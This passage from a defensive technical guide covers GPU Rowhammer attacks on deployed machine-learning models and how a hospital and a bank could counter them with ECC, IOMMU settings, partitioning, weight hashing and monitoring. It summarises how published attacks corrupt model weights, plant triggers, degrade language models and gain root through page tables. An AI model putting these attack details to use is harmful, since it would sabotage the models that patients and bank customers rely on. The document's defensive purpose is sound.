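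Graphics cards have more common causes of failure than memory. The management processor on Delta's cards stopped responding 2,136 times, 67 times as often as a double-bit error occurred, and recovery usually required restarting the whole machine. Cui and colleagues conclude that graphics memory is more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the card's hardware, but they leave out 38,905 memory errors that the cards failed to contain, almost all of them from one faulty card. Their figure fairly describes a typical card but is a poor guide to the damage one faulty card can do.

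Each of Delta's GPU machines was out of service about 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A triage workstation does lighter work and may have less downtime, but the hospital needs a plan for days without the model even if no one attacks it.

Accidental single flips are harder to judge. Delta's cards corrected them without logging them, so there is no rate to apply to the hospital's RTX A4000, where ECC is off. The estimated chance that any one flip would wreck the triage model is about one in 10,000, because the model takes up about 0.6% of a 16-gigabyte card, one in 32 of its weight bits is a top exponent bit, and perhaps half of its weights are positive. Even with one accidental flip a month, an invented and probably pessimistic rate, the hospital would expect to wait more than 800 years for one that wrecked the model. A chatbot that filled most of the card would be more exposed,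 because most flips would land in its weights.

An attacker improves on those odds by choosing where the flip lands. Accidental flips alone therefore give the hospital only a weak reason to worry about wrong answers from the triage model. They give the bank a better reason to turn on ECC across its cards, because it has much more memory that can fail and a fault can affect thousands of payments. The IOMMU and the separation of users here mainly protect against someone who deliberately exploits a flip, so the bank has to justify them by the threat from its co-tenants.

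## Choose protections for the memory and the machine

An operator can make the published attacks much harder within a week, at little cost, by turning on ECC and the IOMMU and changing where jobs run. Better memory has to wait until the operator next buys hardware, and the strongest defences depend on manufacturers. No single setting blocks every route of attack, but ECC and the IOMMU block different ones, so an operator should use both.

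### What NVIDIA told its customers

NVIDIA issued its first Rowhammer notice on 9 July 2025 (The Register, cited in Nussbacher, 2025). According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA wrote that the risk depends on the memory device, the platform and its design, and the system settings. It advised customers to check that system-level ECC, which operators can switch on or off, was on.

Sims reports in *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* that NVIDIA's advice to use ECC covered workstation and data-centre cards from Volta to Blackwell, along with its Jetson boards. Lin and colleagues took the list's length as a hint that several generations may be vulnerable, but the list shows only where NVIDIA recommends ECC, and the published attacks flipped bits on Ampere cards.

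The second notice followed GPUThor. The Next Web dates it to 21 August 2026. As OSG restates it, NVIDIA now recommends several layers:

- ECC on every card that supports it
- an IOMMU that the operator has checked
- data-centre products where more assurance is needed
- monitoring of memory errors and unexpected resets
- a review of who shares each card

CyberInsider (2026) likewise advises administrators to keep ECC on without treating it as a complete defence.

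The advice on data-centre products is too general to guide a purchase. The A10, for example, is a data-centre card, but it uses GDDR6, the type of memory in which GPUThor flipped bits. OSG notes that NVIDIA has not confirmed that the A10 is vulnerable. Test results for the exact GPU model are a better guide.

OSG also points out that GPUThor has no CVE number, the identifier that scanning software uses to look up known flaws. A bank's scan could therefore miss the flaw on a machine with A5000s.

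### This week: settings, drivers and neighbours

On GDDR6 workstation cards, ECC stores its check data in ordinary memory, using 6.25% of it, or about 1 gigabyte on a 16-gigabyte A4000 and 3 gigabytes on an A6000. In tests, ECC also slowed programs by up to 10%. The slowdown may be smaller for a particular model, so an operator should time its own before buying extra cards to compensate.

Administrators can check the setting from the host or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the main system is down. Checking through the controller as well is useful because an intruder with root access to the host could falsify the host's reading.

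**IOMMU.** An administrator may have to turn the IOMMU on in the BIOS and then confirm that Linux is using it to restrict the card, since passthrough mode leaves the card unrestricted. The restriction can slow transfers between the card and main memory. This would hardly affect a triage model that receives an X-ray every few minutes, but the bank should measure the slowdown in its payment system.

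The GPUThor results show why ECC and the IOMMU belong together. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues could use 27 errors against a page table, but 26 of them led to root access only when the IOMMU was off. Turning the IOMMU on therefore left one usable error, though a faster way to bypass it could make the others useful again.

If bit flips are randomly distributed, a whole A6000 should contain about three triple flips. An attacker who hammered one bank a day would need about four months to find one. The team found theirs after hammering only four banks, so an attacker may need less time than this estimate.

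Driver updates can remove the flaws that let GPUBreach get past the IOMMU, but the operator has to ask NVIDIA which version contains the fix.

Untrusted users should not share a card with an important model. The bank would be safer still keeping them on separate machines, because a contractor who gains root through one card controls the whole host, including the fraud model on another card.

The Hacker News reports that the researchers also advise restricting untrusted GPU code. On the hospital workstation, only the account that runs the triage service needs the graphics card. Linux can block every other ordinary account from using the card, with no loss of speed.

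| Measure | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | 6.25% of memory; up to 10% of speed | Crashes from double flips; rare silent corruption |
| IOMMU | Slower transfers in some systems | The card's own memory; the host, if the driver has flaws |
| Driver update | Testing and a restart | Weak memory cells |
| Separate machines | Idle capacity | Attacks through the network or a stolen administrator account |
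| Card access for one account only | An administrator's time | Malicious code inside the service itself |

### Time-sharing and partitioning

With time-slicing, the fraud model's weights can stay in the card's memory while a contractor's job takes its turn. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several users' jobs run at once. This uses the card more fully but, like time-slicing, leaves everyone's data in one pool of memory.

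Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each partition of a GPU its own processors, memory controllers and share of the memory. Hammering disturbs only nearby rows in the same memory bank, so a contractor in one partition should not be able to flip bits in a fraud model in another.

The contractor's own page tables are a harder case because they lie in the contractor's partition, where hammering could still reach them. If a bit flip made an entry point to the fraud model's memory, only a hardware check of the final address against the partition's limits would stop the attack. Lin and colleagues did not test this for *GPUBreach*, because MIG runs mainly on server cards with HBM, on which nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack.

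None of the four GPU models on which GPUThor flipped bits supports MIG, so with those cards the bank can instead give a job a whole card or, better, a whole machine. On newer server cards, MIG is clearly better than time-slicing, though each partition has a fixed size and cannot use memory that another leaves idle.

### At the next purchase

A buyer should consider memory type first. GPUThor caused no bit flips in HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards, but a better attack could, so the buyer should also consider what happens after a flip.

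| Feature | Where NVIDIA offers it | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-die ECC | Newer cards with HBM3 or GDDR7 | Corrections inside the memory chip | Several flips in one word |
| Error containment | A100 and later server cards | Stops only the job that met the error | Silent corruption |
| RAS Repair | Some Blackwell cards | Replaces part of the memory after repeated failures | A slower version of the same attack |

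On-die ECC corrects small errors before the data leaves the memory chip, and cards that have it turn it on automatically. The card's own ECC can then handle the remaining errors. However, the card's error counts don't show how many cells are flipping, so a low count is less reassuring than on an A6000. Attacks on DDR5 main memory have already caused bit flips despite on-die ECC.

Error containment helps the bank more than the hospital. If a contractor's job causes an uncorrectable error, containment should keep the bank's fraud model running. The hospital's triage workstation runs only one service, so containment would not help if the error hit the triage job.

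Server cards cost several times as much as workstation cards, and few buyers could justify the extra cost by the risk of Rowhammer alone. But a bank that is buying them anyway for speed or memory gets containment and partitioning at no extra cost. It should use these features, because a server card in time-slicing mode still puts every user's data in one pool of memory.

### Ask whoever controls the settings

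Customers who rent a card may be unable to change any of this, as the GPUThor team found with ECC. A bank considering a rented machine should ask these questions before it signs:

- Is ECC on, and will it stay on if the provider moves the job to another machine?
- Does any other customer use the same card, or another card in the same host?
- Does the IOMMU limit the card to the bank's own virtual machine?
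- What does the provider do with a card that has run out of spare memory rows?

The last question matters because a memory bank with no spare rows can't replace its faulty ones. Lin and colleagues found that errors in such a bank return in the same places after every reset, so an attacker can plan an attack that uses them. A provider that only resets a card with such a bank before renting it out again gives the next customer memory in its weakest state.

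Exclusive use of a machine costs more than sharing one. The Next Web notes that many GPU clouds make their money by selling shared time by the hour, and that short-term capacity costs about twice as much as long-term capacity. A bank needs its fraud model all day, so a longer contract could offset part of the price of a dedicated machine.

For the hospital, the obstacle is usually the vendor's support agreement. The hospital should ask whether the vendor has tested the triage software with ECC on, and how much slower it ran. It should also ask who may change the BIOS, which driver versions the vendor accepts, and whether support engineers check the settings after each visit. A vendor may have a good reason to refuse a change, such as a model that already fills the card's memory. Habit is not a good reason, especially when a 100-megabyte model runs on a 16-gigabyte card.

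### What only manufacturers can add

The next defences have to be built into the memory chips and their controllers. Sims describes one of them, refresh management (RFM), as more effective than earlier protections. Target Row Refresh, an earlier protection, has to fit its extra refreshes into the time set aside for scheduled ones. With RFM, the controller counts activations in each bank and gives the chip additional time for protective refreshes when the count reaches a limit.

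A busy memory bank therefore gets more protection than a quiet one. But the controller's count covers the whole bank, so the chip still has to identify which rows are under attack, and decoy accesses may cause it to pick the wrong ones. Sims adds that the DDR5 and GDDR6 standards include RFM, but studies indicate that processors' DDR5 controllers do not yet use it. Buyers should ask whether both the chip and the controller use RFM in the product they are considering.

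Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) counts how often each row is activated. When a count gets too high, the memory chip signals the controller to pause while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows.

If the limit were 4,000 activations, the rows on both sides of a cell could reach it and their total of 8,000 would still be below the 12,300 that flipped the weakest cell in the GPUThor tests. GPUThor's 110,000 activations of one row would trigger about 27 protective refreshes in each 32-millisecond window. A 12-bit counter would be enough, and it would take up less than 0.1% of a 2-kilobyte row.

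Delay is the larger drawback, because the chip has to update a count at every activation, including those from legitimate programs. A malicious program could also trigger protective pauses on purpose to slow other programs sharing the memory. Lin and colleagues say that researchers have not explored the delay, bandwidth or storage overhead of such defences on graphics cards, so a bank has no measured figure to use in its budget.

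A stronger error-correcting code would help even if cells continued to flip. Consider a code that corrects two flips in a 16-byte word and detects three. It would need about 17 check bits per word, or 13% of the data size, compared with 6.25% now. With the A5000's flip rate and the same assumption that flips fall at random, the expected number of uncorrectable words in four banks would fall from 266 to about 0.5. Silent corruption would need at least four flips in one word, and the expected number of such words is

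n⁴ / 24N³,

or about 0.0007 for the same four banks, compared with 0.5 words with three flips.

IBM described a different approach, Chipkill, for server memory in 1997. It spreads each protected word over several chips so that the system can rebuild the part from a failed chip. The system can therefore repair several bit flips in one chip's part as a single fault, but flips in two or more chips may exceed what the code can repair.

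Chipkill does not fit graphics cards easily. A GDDR6 card normally reads each 32-byte piece of data from one chip, and Chipkill would have to spread it across several. Lin and colleagues expect stronger codes to use a noticeable amount of storage and bandwidth but report no measurements. The 6.25% and 10% figures are for today's weaker code.

Manufacturers could also store a cryptographic checksum with each block of memory. Random damage would pass a 32-bit checksum about once in 4 billion attempts, however many bits flipped. A checksum detects damage but cannot repair it, so an attacker could still stop the service.

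### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing aims to hide a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. The processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. It also signs an attestation, which is a statement of the hardware and software that are running. A bank can verify this statement before sending its fraud model to a rented server.

Encryption hides data but does not reveal whether someone has changed it. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory and stops other software from writing there, but it keeps no cryptographic checksum of the contents. Intel's TDX can keep one, which would catch a flipped bit but not an old copy of the data that an attacker had put back in the same place.

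Encryption without a checksum can make a bit flip in a model worse. One flipped bit in an encrypted 16-byte block makes the whole block decrypt to random values. If the block held eight FP16 weights, there is about a 93% chance that at least one would become infinity, NaN or a number with a magnitude of at least 256. An attacker could no longer choose the new values, but could wreck the model without hitting a top exponent bit.

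That example applies to weights in encrypted main memory. NVIDIA's H100, a server card with HBM, encrypts data travelling to and from the card but not data in the card's memory. It relies on blocking outside access to that memory. The same ECC would still apply to a weight flipped there. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that the channels between processor and card can leak data in confidential-computing systems.

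In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing, each using a device placed between a memory module and the motherboard. WireTap recorded encrypted DDR4 traffic with equipment costing less than $1,000. The encryption turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and WireTap used these repetitions to recover the key that signs attestations for Intel's SGX. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to redirect memory addresses, which let an attacker read or replace protected data on Intel and AMD machines with DDR4.

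TEE.fail extended the recording method to DDR5 and recovered attestation keys from newer systems. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected. TEE.fail also showed that this undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, because a customer could receive a valid-looking attestation for a job running without protection.

All three attacks require someone to open the machine, so a remote intruder or a contractor with an ordinary account could not use them. They matter most to a bank that chose confidential computing because it did not trust the provider's staff, who have that physical access. That bank also needs to know who can enter the server room. The attacks matter less to the hospital, because a person left alone with the workstation for long enough to open it could take the disk instead.

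### The choices for the hospital and the bank

All the costs here are invented to illustrate how an operator could compare the measures. The hospital's A4000 has its IOMMU on and ECC off. If each of its 100 daily X-rays takes two seconds, the 10% slowdown from turning ECC on would add 20 seconds of computing a day. Losing a gigabyte of memory would not affect a 100-megabyte model. The main cost is $400 for half a day of testing, or $80 a year over five years.

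Suppose someone breaks into the workstation once every 20 years, and a successful memory attack costs $1 million. Only 3 in 1,000 of those break-ins would depend on memory, so the average loss is

0.05 × 0.003 × $1,000,000 = $150 a year.

On these figures, ECC is worth $80, especially since it also repairs accidental bit flips. Replacing the card early is not worth $1,500, or $300 a year. The hospital should turn on ECC now, limit the card to the triage service's account, and ask for a card with better memory when the workstation is due for replacement.

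If 20 of the bank's 40 cards were vulnerable GDDR6 models and ECC slowed them by 10%, the bank would need three more cards to restore the lost capacity. At $5,000 each and with a five-year life, the extra cards would cost $3,000 a year. In the earlier ranking, ECC cut average losses from memory attacks from $24,000 a year to $2,400, a saving of $21,600. ECC would therefore pay for itself even if the true saving were only a seventh of that.

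Separating users does more for the bank because, even with ECC, it would still lose an average of $62,400 a year to co-tenants, nearly all of it through software flaws. The bank could move the fraud model to two of its HBM machines, each with four cards, and keep contractors off them. If the model needed only two of the eight cards and the other six sat idle, the bank would waste $18,000 a year, based on a price of $15,000 per card spread over five years. If separation halved the remaining loss from co-tenants, it would save $31,200 a year.

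The bank can reduce the waste by using the idle cards for other production models run by the same trusted staff. The contractors can keep the GDDR6 machines, with ECC and the IOMMU turned on, if those machines hold no customer data or passwords to the fraud system.

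## Check that the running model is the approved one

A hospital or bank can check that the weights in use are the approved ones by comparing the weights in the card's memory with a trusted copy. ECC and the IOMMU do not provide this check. For a small model, the comparison takes almost no computing time, and it detects a changed weight whether the cause was Rowhammer, an intruder or a faulty memory cell. It does not detect altered program code, or a model that someone poisoned before the operator approved it.

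### Signing the model file

A supplier can sign a model so that customers can check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. The signing program computes a hash of each file in the model, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It then signs the list of hashes with a private key that only the supplier holds. The customer checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the list.

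*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a common format in which one signature covers the weights, configuration files and anything else the model needs. NVIDIA uses this format to sign model versions.

An attacker can also sign a malicious model with their own key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) therefore advises customers to decide first whose signatures they trust. It also advises suppliers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

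The signature can only detect changes made between signing and checking. If a bit flips in the card's memory an hour after the model loads, checking the file again the next morning will find nothing wrong.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that the host's processor usually checks the weights before they reach the card. This leaves a gap even during loading, between the check and the first use, when an attacker could alter the weights. They propose computing the hashes on the card instead. Their sample loading code still leaves a smaller gap, because it hashes the file and then reads it from the disk again to load the model. A loader should read the file once and hash the same bytes that it loads.

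### Checking the weights in memory

A run-time check repeats the comparison while the model is in use:

1. The operator verifies the signed file and loads the model on a trusted machine with the same software and type of card. A program divides the loaded weights into blocks of, say, 2 megabytes and stores a hash of each block. It cannot reuse the hashes of the file, because the serving software may rearrange the weights or change their number format.
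2. On the live machine, the program recomputes the hash of every block on a schedule and compares it with the stored one.
3. If a hash differs, the program reloads that block from the verified file and raises an alarm.

The program has to read every weight, which sets a minimum time for the check. A language model with 7 billion FP16 weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and an RTX A6000 can read its memory at up to 768 gigabytes a second. The check therefore takes at least

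14 / 768 = 0.018 seconds.

More frequent checks use more of the card's memory bandwidth but leave fewer decisions exposed. The last column gives figures for the bank's payment system, assuming 100 payments a second.

| Time between checks | Share of memory bandwidth | Payments scored before a change is found, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.8% | 100 |
| 10 seconds | 0.18% | 1,000 |
| 1 minute | 0.03% | 6,000 |
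| 1 hour | 0.0005% | 360,000 |

These figures are minimums, because computing the hashes may take longer than reading the weights. Spoczynski and Melara claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but an A6000 needs 1.3 milliseconds just to read a gigabyte, so their figure could only hold on a card with faster memory. The operator should time the check on its own card. If an 18-millisecond interruption is too long, the program can spread the check out. The 14 gigabytes make up 7,000 blocks, so checking about 117 blocks a second covers the whole model in a minute.

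A card-fraud model is probably much smaller than 14 gigabytes, so the bank could check it every second. The scan-triage model is even smaller, at 100 megabytes, and the A6000 could read it in about 0.13 milliseconds. The hospital takes only 100 chest X-rays a day, so it could check every weight before every scan.

### Choosing a hash that an attacker cannot cheat

A simple checksum, such as the sum of the weights in a block, catches accidental errors but misses changes that cancel out, such as adding 64 to one weight and subtracting 64 from another. RADAR, a 2021 scheme that stored a short checksum for each group of weights, had this weakness. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that an attacker who knew how RADAR worked could get past it with two coordinated bit changes, compared with one for an unprotected model.

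A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 prevents this because nobody knows a practical way to change the model without changing its hash. A keyed hash also protects against someone who overwrites the stored hashes, because they cannot compute matching ones without the secret key.

The key and the stored hashes should stay off the card. If the card computes a keyed hash, the key passes through its memory, where an attacker who controls the page tables could read it or alter the hashing program. Copying the weights back to the host and hashing them there is safer but slower. Spoczynski and Melara say that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes, which implies about half a minute for the 14-gigabyte model but well under a second for the scan-triage model. The hospital can therefore use the safer method for every scan. Neither method is reliable once an attacker has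 root on the host, because the attacker can then make the check report any result.

An attacker who can write to the card's memory could also change the weights just after a check and restore them before the next one. Running the checks at random times makes this risky for the attacker. If they run once a minute on average and each change lasts 10 seconds, the checks have about a 15% chance of catching any one change and a 96% chance of catching at least one of 20.

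A hospital whose vendor offers no run-time check could reload the weights every night. This limits how long a changed weight can do harm, but it destroys the evidence that anything changed.

### Making the model less sensitive to flips

Developers can also alter the model so that a flipped bit does less damage before anyone notices it. Many of these defences seem effective only when the attacker doesn't know about them.

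With clipping, the software records the smallest and largest weight in each layer and moves any weight outside that range back to the nearest limit. A flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 then does little harm. An informed attacker can choose flips that stay within the range, as Guo and colleagues did in their search for flips that plant false answers in language models. *BitHydra* (2025) tested clipping against flips that make a language model write needlessly long answers. On a DeepSeek-R1 model, clipping reduced the share of answers that reached the length limit to 79%, but the average answer was still about 1,787 tokens long.

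Eight-bit weights limit the damage in a similar way. Yao and colleagues found that a single flip in an 8-bit model caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time, but they overcame this in their DeepHammer attack by choosing which bits to flip. The step sizes are also vulnerable, because software often stores them as floating-point numbers. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small step size would enlarge every weight that uses it, so a hash check should cover the step sizes as well as the weights.

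Fault-tolerant training flips random bits while the model learns. If θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and e for a random set of flips, training looks for the weights that

minimise the average of L(θ with flips e) over many random e.

A model that tolerates random bit flips may still fail when an attacker chooses the most damaging ones. Ordinary retraining is not a reliable substitute for checking the running model either. *BitHydra* retrained its language models on new examples to shift the bits that the attack relied on, but the attack still pushed the average answer above 1,775 tokens on every model.

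Redundant copies are harder to defeat. The software stores three copies of a critical bit in different places and uses the value that at least two of them share. Suppose the vendor did this for one bit in each of the scan-triage model's 25 million weights, and one memory bit in 75,000 could flip, as on the A6000 in the GPUThor tests. The expected number of weights with two copies on weak cells would be

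25,000,000 × 3 / 75,000² ≈ 0.013,

so an attacker would have about a 1% chance of finding even one, for any given position of the model in memory. An attacker who could write anywhere on the card would just change all three copies.

Protecting only the most critical weights takes fewer resources. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) tested this against the search from *Bit-Flip Attack*, with up to ten flips allowed. Without protection, ResNet-18 lost an average of 89% of its accuracy. Protecting 100 weights reduced the loss to 59%, and protecting 100,000, about 1% of the model, reduced it to zero. An attacker who knew which weights were protected could still search the other 99% and use more than ten flips.

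*Rotated Robustness* mixes the weights so that no single one matters as much. If x is a layer's input, W its weights and R a rotation matrix, then

xW = (xR)(RᵀW),

because R multiplied by its transpose Rᵀ leaves everything unchanged. The layer gives the same output, but each stored number is now a blend of several original weights. Recreating the effect of one damaging flip therefore took substantially more bit changes. It took only one to six with Forget and Rewire, a 2024 defence that rearranges how a language model uses its weights. The test covered three damaging flips already found in the original models, so it does not rule out new weak points in the rotated ones. It also left out attacks on the step sizes.

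In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) add random dummy operations while the model runs, so that a carefully chosen bit flip has the effect of a random one. Their method covers program code as well as weights, and they tested it against attackers who responded by using more flips. It should suit 8-bit models better than FP16 models, which a single random flip can ruin.

### SANAI: error correction hidden in the weights

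*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed tests against informed attackers. It first finds a model's fragile layers by flipping bits in one layer at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. It then computes check bits for the top few bits of each weight in those layers and hides them in the lowest bits of weights in sturdier layers, where a change hardly matters. The software can later use the check bits to repair damaged weights.

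In the version for language models, the code can repair up to 12 wrong bits in each group of 12 weights. Each weight has only one sign bit, so an attacker who flips only sign bits can't exceed that limit in a protected layer. In one test, the code fully repaired an 8-billion-weight model after more than a million sign flips.

A lighter version for image models can repair up to four bits in each group of 24 weights. At first, neighbouring weights shared a group, and 500 chosen bit flips put more than four errors into 22 of the groups. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten labels. Rahaman and colleagues then used a secret key to decide which weights shared a group. The same 500 flips put at most three errors in any group, and accuracy returned to 94.9%. On a task with 1,000 labels, however, accuracy stayed at 1.5% even after the code had repaired every group, because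 90% of the weights had no protection.

They also tested attackers who knew the code. Without a defence, 26 bit flips ruined Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. When the grouping was public, the attacker needed about 600 flips to do the same damage. When it was secret, the code repaired the damage from as many as 1,300. An attacker who had the key could succeed again, using 650 flips to raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 18 to 1,170. The repair software needs the key, so someone who had taken over the machine could probably find it.

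The main claim is that models stay within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy with 12% of bits wrong, but some lost more. The image model ViT-B/16 fell from 85.6% to 77.9%, and EfficientNet-B0 from 62.9% to 53.2%. An error rate of 12% is about 9,000 times the share of bits that GPUThor could flip on the A6000. The tests with chosen flips are therefore more relevant to Rowhammer, although Rahaman and colleagues simulated those flips in software.

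They also designed a circuit that checks weights whenever a chip reads them, which would remove the wait between checks. It adds 0.41% to the area of a small test processor. The circuit detects errors, but software has to repair them, and an operator cannot add the circuit to an existing graphics card.

| Defence | Accuracy cost without an attack | Other cost | What an informed attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
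| Clipping weights | None, since normal weights are within the range | One range check per weight | Choose flips within the range |
| 8-bit weights | Small with careful calibration | None; halves memory compared with FP16 | Search for a few damaging bits |
| Fault-tolerant training | Depends on the model | Retraining and a new validation | Search for the worst flips |
| Three copies of one bit per 32-bit weight | None | 6.25% more memory | Look for two copies on weak cells |
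| Rotation | None apart from rounding | Extra arithmetic | Change many more bits, or attack the step sizes |
| SANAI | None measurable in the smaller image tests | Time to decode; no extra memory | Steal the key, or attack unprotected layers |

For the scan-triage model, a hash check before each scan is a better choice than any of these hardening methods, because it takes less than a second and requires no change to the model. Hardening makes more sense for a large language model, where a complete check takes longer and a few bit flips may do harm before the next check.

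### Known test inputs and replayed payments

Test inputs with known answers check the whole path from input to score, including program code that a weight check does not cover. The bank could send its fraud model 20 known frauds and 20 known honest payments every minute, which would add less than 1% to its load. A model that gave every payment the same answer would get half of these test payments wrong.

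Test questions can also reveal tampering in a language model whose answers still read well. SilentStriker, an attack designed to keep a model's text fluent, used 160 bit flips to cut the exam score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70% to 37% in tests by Rahaman and colleagues. A hundred questions would normally be enough to detect a drop that large. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell only from 78.5% to 76%, which a test of a few hundred questions could easily miss.

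If an attack makes the model wrong on a share r of inputs, n random test inputs have a chance of

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

of including at least one. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/r, or 3,000 tests for an error that affects one input in 1,000. Even that many would miss a planted trigger unless one of them contained the pattern.

Comparing exact scores is more sensitive than comparing decisions. The same model should give the same score for the same input, apart from small rounding differences. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to check language models by replaying queries on a trusted copy. Within 300 tokens of output, it could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had switched to 4-bit weights. Such a switch changes most of the weights, so a single flipped bit could be much harder to detect. An attack that plants a trigger may not change the scores on ordinary inputs at all.

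The bank can check for triggers by replaying real payments instead of invented ones. Suppose it sends a random 1% of payments to a trusted copy of the model, on a machine that contractors cannot use, and compares the scores. If a fraudster makes 200 payments containing the trigger, the chance that at least one is replayed is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The second machine would need to score only one payment a second.

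### What a check of the weights misses

A hash of the weights would not detect the altered library code that GPUBreach used to ruin image models. Code in ordinary main memory is vulnerable too. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied models that developers had compiled into stand-alone programs and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits in each program's code. On real DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 bit flips reduced the models to random guessing, including models with quantized weights. The attacker needed to know only the model's structure.

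An operator can hash a program's code in main memory the same way as its weights. Users cannot normally inspect the library code on the graphics card, so the practical alternative there is to use known test inputs and replays. The trusted copy must run on a different machine, or the same altered code could corrupt both results.

A language model's cached keys and values need their own check because they change with every prompt and have no approved copy. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes storing a hash when the serving software finishes a block of cached data, and recomputing it each time a request reuses the block. If the hashes differ, the software discards the block and processes the text again. The paper describes a fast, non-cryptographic hash as sufficient because Rowhammer changes only a few bits. Such a hash may not be sufficient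 against an attacker who controls the page tables and can write any data. The check also wouldn't stop BlockJack, which leaves the cached data intact.

A model poisoned before approval passes every hash check, and a replay would not reveal the fault because both copies would give the same wrong answer. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. But a supplier can also sign a statement of which data and process produced the model. If someone later finds false examples in one of those datasets, the hospital can use the statement to check whether its triage model was trained on them.

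## Monitor, respond and meet the rules

A failed weight check shows that the model has changed, but not whether an attacker or a worn memory cell changed it. The graphics card's error records can help find the cause, and they may give warning days before an attack succeeds. But the records have gaps, so an attack can continue without raising the error counts. The hospital and the bank therefore need a plan that works even if they never learn the cause.

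### Signals worth recording

With ECC on, an NVIDIA card counts the errors it finds. The operator can combine those counts with a record of the model's output.

| Signal | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | Single flips that ECC repaired | The count largely stops after a few thousand |
| Uncorrectable errors | Damage that ECC detected but could not repair | The program that hits the error may be the victim's |
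| Retired rows | Rows that the card has replaced, or will replace, with spares | Silent corruption does not retire a row |
| Card resets | A crash or a repair | Most have nothing to do with memory |
| Model output | A change in flags or scores | A planted trigger barely affects it |

Corrected errors give the earliest warning, because most flips during a search for usable weak cells are single-bit errors, which the card corrects and counts. GPUThor's search took about four days with ECC on, so an administrator who reacts on the first day can remove the attacker's job in time.

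The counter has to be read often, though. With ECC off, the A6000 produced an average of 14,311 flips per bank in a day of hammering, or about 10 a minute. If ECC corrected errors at a similar rate, the count would reach 3,000 in about five hours. By then the counter may have almost stopped, as Lin and colleagues found, so someone who checked it daily might see the same number as the day before and conclude that the card was healthy.

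A monitoring program should therefore read the counter every minute, store the readings on another machine and raise an alarm when the count climbs quickly. A count already in the thousands needs investigating even if it isn't rising. The operator also has to check any default alarm threshold. BlueField, NVIDIA's network processor, reports corrected memory errors to the operating system only after 5,000 of them, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide*. A graphics card's counter might never reach a threshold that high.

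The card logs silent corruption as a corrected error, so no counter reliably reveals it. The log doesn't record where corrected errors occurred, so an administrator cannot tell which one is dangerous. A weight check can find damage to the model's weights, but for damage to a page table, the operator depends on having noticed the attacker's earlier search for vulnerable memory.

Uncorrectable errors leave better evidence. The driver logs their location, and the sample entries in NVIDIA's memory-error note (2023) include the number of the affected process. That process may be the victim's, because ECC finds the damage when a program reads it, and the victim may read it before the attacker does. In the log, code 94 marks an error that the card confined to one application, and code 95 marks one that it could not confine. Code 63 marks a recorded row replacement, and code 64 marks a failure to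 record one. On some Blackwell cards, code 160 marks a larger memory repair, according to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*, and an alarm written for older cards would miss it.

The card also reports how many spare rows its banks have left. In NVIDIA's example, 635 banks still have all eight spares, three have seven and two have only one. That makes 17 replacements, 14 of them in the last two banks. An administrator who watched only the total might not realise that those two banks were nearly out of spares.

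Some alarms are caused by neither an attack nor wear. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a counter that showed 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 errors, the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold, because of a miscalculation that a driver update fixed. The counter covered SRAM, the small, fast memory inside the processor, which Rowhammer does not affect. NVIDIA expects background radiation to cause a low level of uncorrectable SRAM errors in healthy cards, so an alarm for Rowhammer should count only DRAM errors.

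Changes in the model's output can reveal faults that the card doesn't record. Suppose the hospital's triage model flags an average of three scans a day. By chance, it would flag none on about 5% of days, and none on any particular pair of consecutive days about 0.25% of the time. An alarm triggered by two consecutive days without a flag would go off falsely about once a year, which a radiology department could tolerate.

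The bank gets an answer much sooner. At 100 payments a second, a model that normally blocks 1% of payments blocks about 60 a minute, plus or minus eight. If it blocked 120, chance could not explain the rise, but a wave of real fraud could. Replaying some of the blocked payments on the trusted copy would distinguish real fraud from a corrupted model, because the trusted copy would also block the extra payments if the fraud were real.

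### Tell an attack from a failing card

Three tests can narrow down the cause. The bank should first compare the times of the errors with the times when each person's jobs ran on the card. Suppose 12 people use the card, each for 10% of the time, and there have been two separate bursts of errors. The chance that both bursts coincide with the same person's jobs by accident is about 11%. With four bursts, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

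The bank should count bursts of errors rather than single errors, because one bad cell can cause several errors within minutes. Even a strong match does not prove guilt, because a large training job uses more memory than a small one and so is more likely to use a faulty cell. The person's account may also have been stolen.

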